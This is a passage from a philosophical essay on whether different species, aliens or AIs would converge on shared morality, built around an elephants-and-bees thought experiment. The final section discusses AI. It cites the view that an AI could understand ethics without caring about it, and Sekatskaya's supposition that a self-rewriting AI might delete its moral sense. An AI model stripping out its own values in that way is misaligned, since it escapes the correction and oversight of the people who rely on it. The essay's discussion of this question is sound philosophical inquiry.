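
They first disagree about the sick. The elephants nurse sick companions, while the bees make sick workers leave the hive and die. A hive has 30 workers with a fatal illness, and the bees believe that each will infect five others if she stays. If the bees are right, the choice is between 30 deaths and 180, and the elephants can see why the sick can't stay in the hive. If the illness turns out not to be infectious, the bees lose their reason for sending them away. Once they know the facts, the two species can agree in either case.

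The elephants next ask why the bees rob weaker hives of their honey. The bees say it is right to do whatever is good for the hive. But robbing the other hive may destroy it, and it is a hive too. If the bees think hives matter, consistency gives them a reason to stop. They could say only their own hive matters, but then they would have to accept that bees in other hives can say the same. The bees might in turn ask the elephants why only individual elephants matter.

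Suppose both species accept these criticisms. The elephants now care equally about every individual, and the bees about every hive. Both have become impartial, but they still disagree about whether they should be impartial between individuals or between hives.

In a third case, thirty workers have an illness that isn't infectious, and they will recover if the others feed them through the winter. Feeding them won't cause anyone to starve, but it will leave too little honey for the hive to divide in spring and found a new colony. The elephants think the thirty should live. The bees think a new colony is worth more than thirty workers out of ten thousand. The two species agree about all the facts. The bees are also consistent, because each of the thirty would say the same if someone else were ill.

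The elephants could argue that a colony can't be better or worse off. The bees could reply that a swarm gathers information and chooses a home, and that an elephant is also a colony, made of cells, and doesn't grieve for the ones it loses. The elephants would say that cells feel nothing, but that only answers the bees if feelings are what matter, which the bees have never claimed.

The elephants might make more progress by asking why a worker should be devoted to the hive. If a bee answers that workers are lost and miserable without a hive, she has appealed to the good of individual workers. Korsgaard makes a similar point about people who say that everyone needs to belong to a particular community. Because they are arguing on behalf of all human beings, their concern already extends beyond their own community. But a bee who says that the hive matters in itself has not appealed to the good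 of individual workers.

The elephants could also appeal to pain. A worker presumably dislikes her own pain and would be glad to end it if she could do so without harming the hive. She might come to accept that other workers' pain matters in the same way. The two species could then agree that the thirty should not suffer, but still disagree about whether they should die.

Parfit would have to say that at least one side is still missing something, but it is hard to say what. De Lazari-Radek and Singer could point out that natural selection explains the bees' devotion to the hive and much of the elephants' concern for individuals, since elephants look after their young and their relatives. If both species discount these influences, they are left with the idea of impartiality, which they already share.

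### Would alien civilisations agree?

The same question arises about intelligent aliens, who would probably have had far longer to think than we have. Korsgaard expects them to share our most general concepts, because if they do science, they must have asked what they ought to believe, and so they know what it is to look for reasons. She treats "right" and "good" as names for problems that any reflective being faces, but allows that aliens might solve these problems differently because the problems take a different form for them.

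Street imagines an alien who has evaluative concepts but disagrees with us completely about what is worth doing. She thinks this alien could still follow and accept her argument against realism. Aliens and humans might therefore agree about the nature of morality even if they disagree about what is moral. This assumes that the alien shares our standards for what counts as good evidence, and Street thinks a version of her argument also applies to realism about those standards.

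Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), by the philosophers Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill, asks whether people in the far future would agree about what makes a future good, and compares humans with aliens and AIs. Moorhouse and MacAskill doubt that even humans would agree. People now agree that things like health and wealth are valuable because they are useful for almost any purpose, but this agreement could break down once everyone has plenty. People have also done very little moral reflection so far, and their views may move further apart as they do more.

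Moorhouse and MacAskill also argue that neither realism nor antirealism gives us much reason to expect people to reach agreement and act on it. If realism is true, the correct view may seem so strange that people who learn it are not moved by it, or prefer not to learn it. If antirealism is true, people have too many choices to make for agreement to be likely. Even two people who want to maximise happiness would have to agree about exactly which experiences are best, and they might also disagree about how to reflect, such as how much weight to give to simplicity.

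Moorhouse and MacAskill then compare three possibilities. In the first, hardly anyone converges with anyone who starts from different preferences. In the second, humans largely converge with each other, but aliens and AIs don't converge with humans. In the third, a reasonably high proportion of humans, aliens and AIs all converge. They find the second less plausible than the other two, although it is a common view. They think that shared human preferences are too vague to bring all humans to the same detailed view. If humans do converge, the cause is probably something about the world, such as the strength of the arguments or the nature of good experiences, and that should affect aliens as well.

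This is a good argument about detailed agreement. It depends on the assumption that people could agree about a great deal and still lose most of what would make the future valuable, because small differences would matter so much. Convergence of content requires agreement only on a short list of general principles. Shared human feelings could well be strong enough to bring most people to condemn killing babies for convenience, yet might have no effect on a species like the bees. For principles of that kind, there is still a serious possibility that humans converge only with each other.

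Forethought also recommends giving more weight to the third possibility when deciding what to do, partly because we could achieve more if it were true. That is a reason to act as if aliens would agree with us, but it isn't evidence that they would. Forethought is more hopeful about compromise. Aliens who wanted one kind of planet and humans who wanted another could each get nearly everything they cared about. A successful bargain might look like moral agreement, but either side could have reason to drop it if its bargaining position improved.

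### Language models are not a second species

Some writers ask the same question about artificial intelligence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom holds that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal. If he is right, an AI might understand ethics perfectly and not care about it. Dan Hendrycks and colleagues, in *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), list three premises behind the hope that highly intelligent AIs would be moral: there are moral truths that reason can discover, these truths are good for humans, and AIs that knew them would act on them. They think it would be unwise to rely on all three.

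Sekatskaya (2026) is more hopeful in *Against Coercion*, arguing that AIs might come to share our morality because moral truths can be discovered, like mathematical ones, or because any agents who need to cooperate will adopt similar norms. She doesn't think either is certain. An AI that could rewrite itself might delete its moral sense, and she expects it to keep it only if the AI identifies with its values and humans don't impose them by force.

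Today's language models can't settle the question, because they learn from human writing. As Sekatskaya says, they absorb the moral patterns in it, and developers then train them further towards behaviour that people approve of. If such a model produces the sentence "killing cubs is wrong", it may be repeating what humans have written, much as the apes learned "good" and "bad" from their caregivers. A fairer test would use artificial agents that had developed a language and a way of living together without any human text, and check whether they came up with a word for "wrong".
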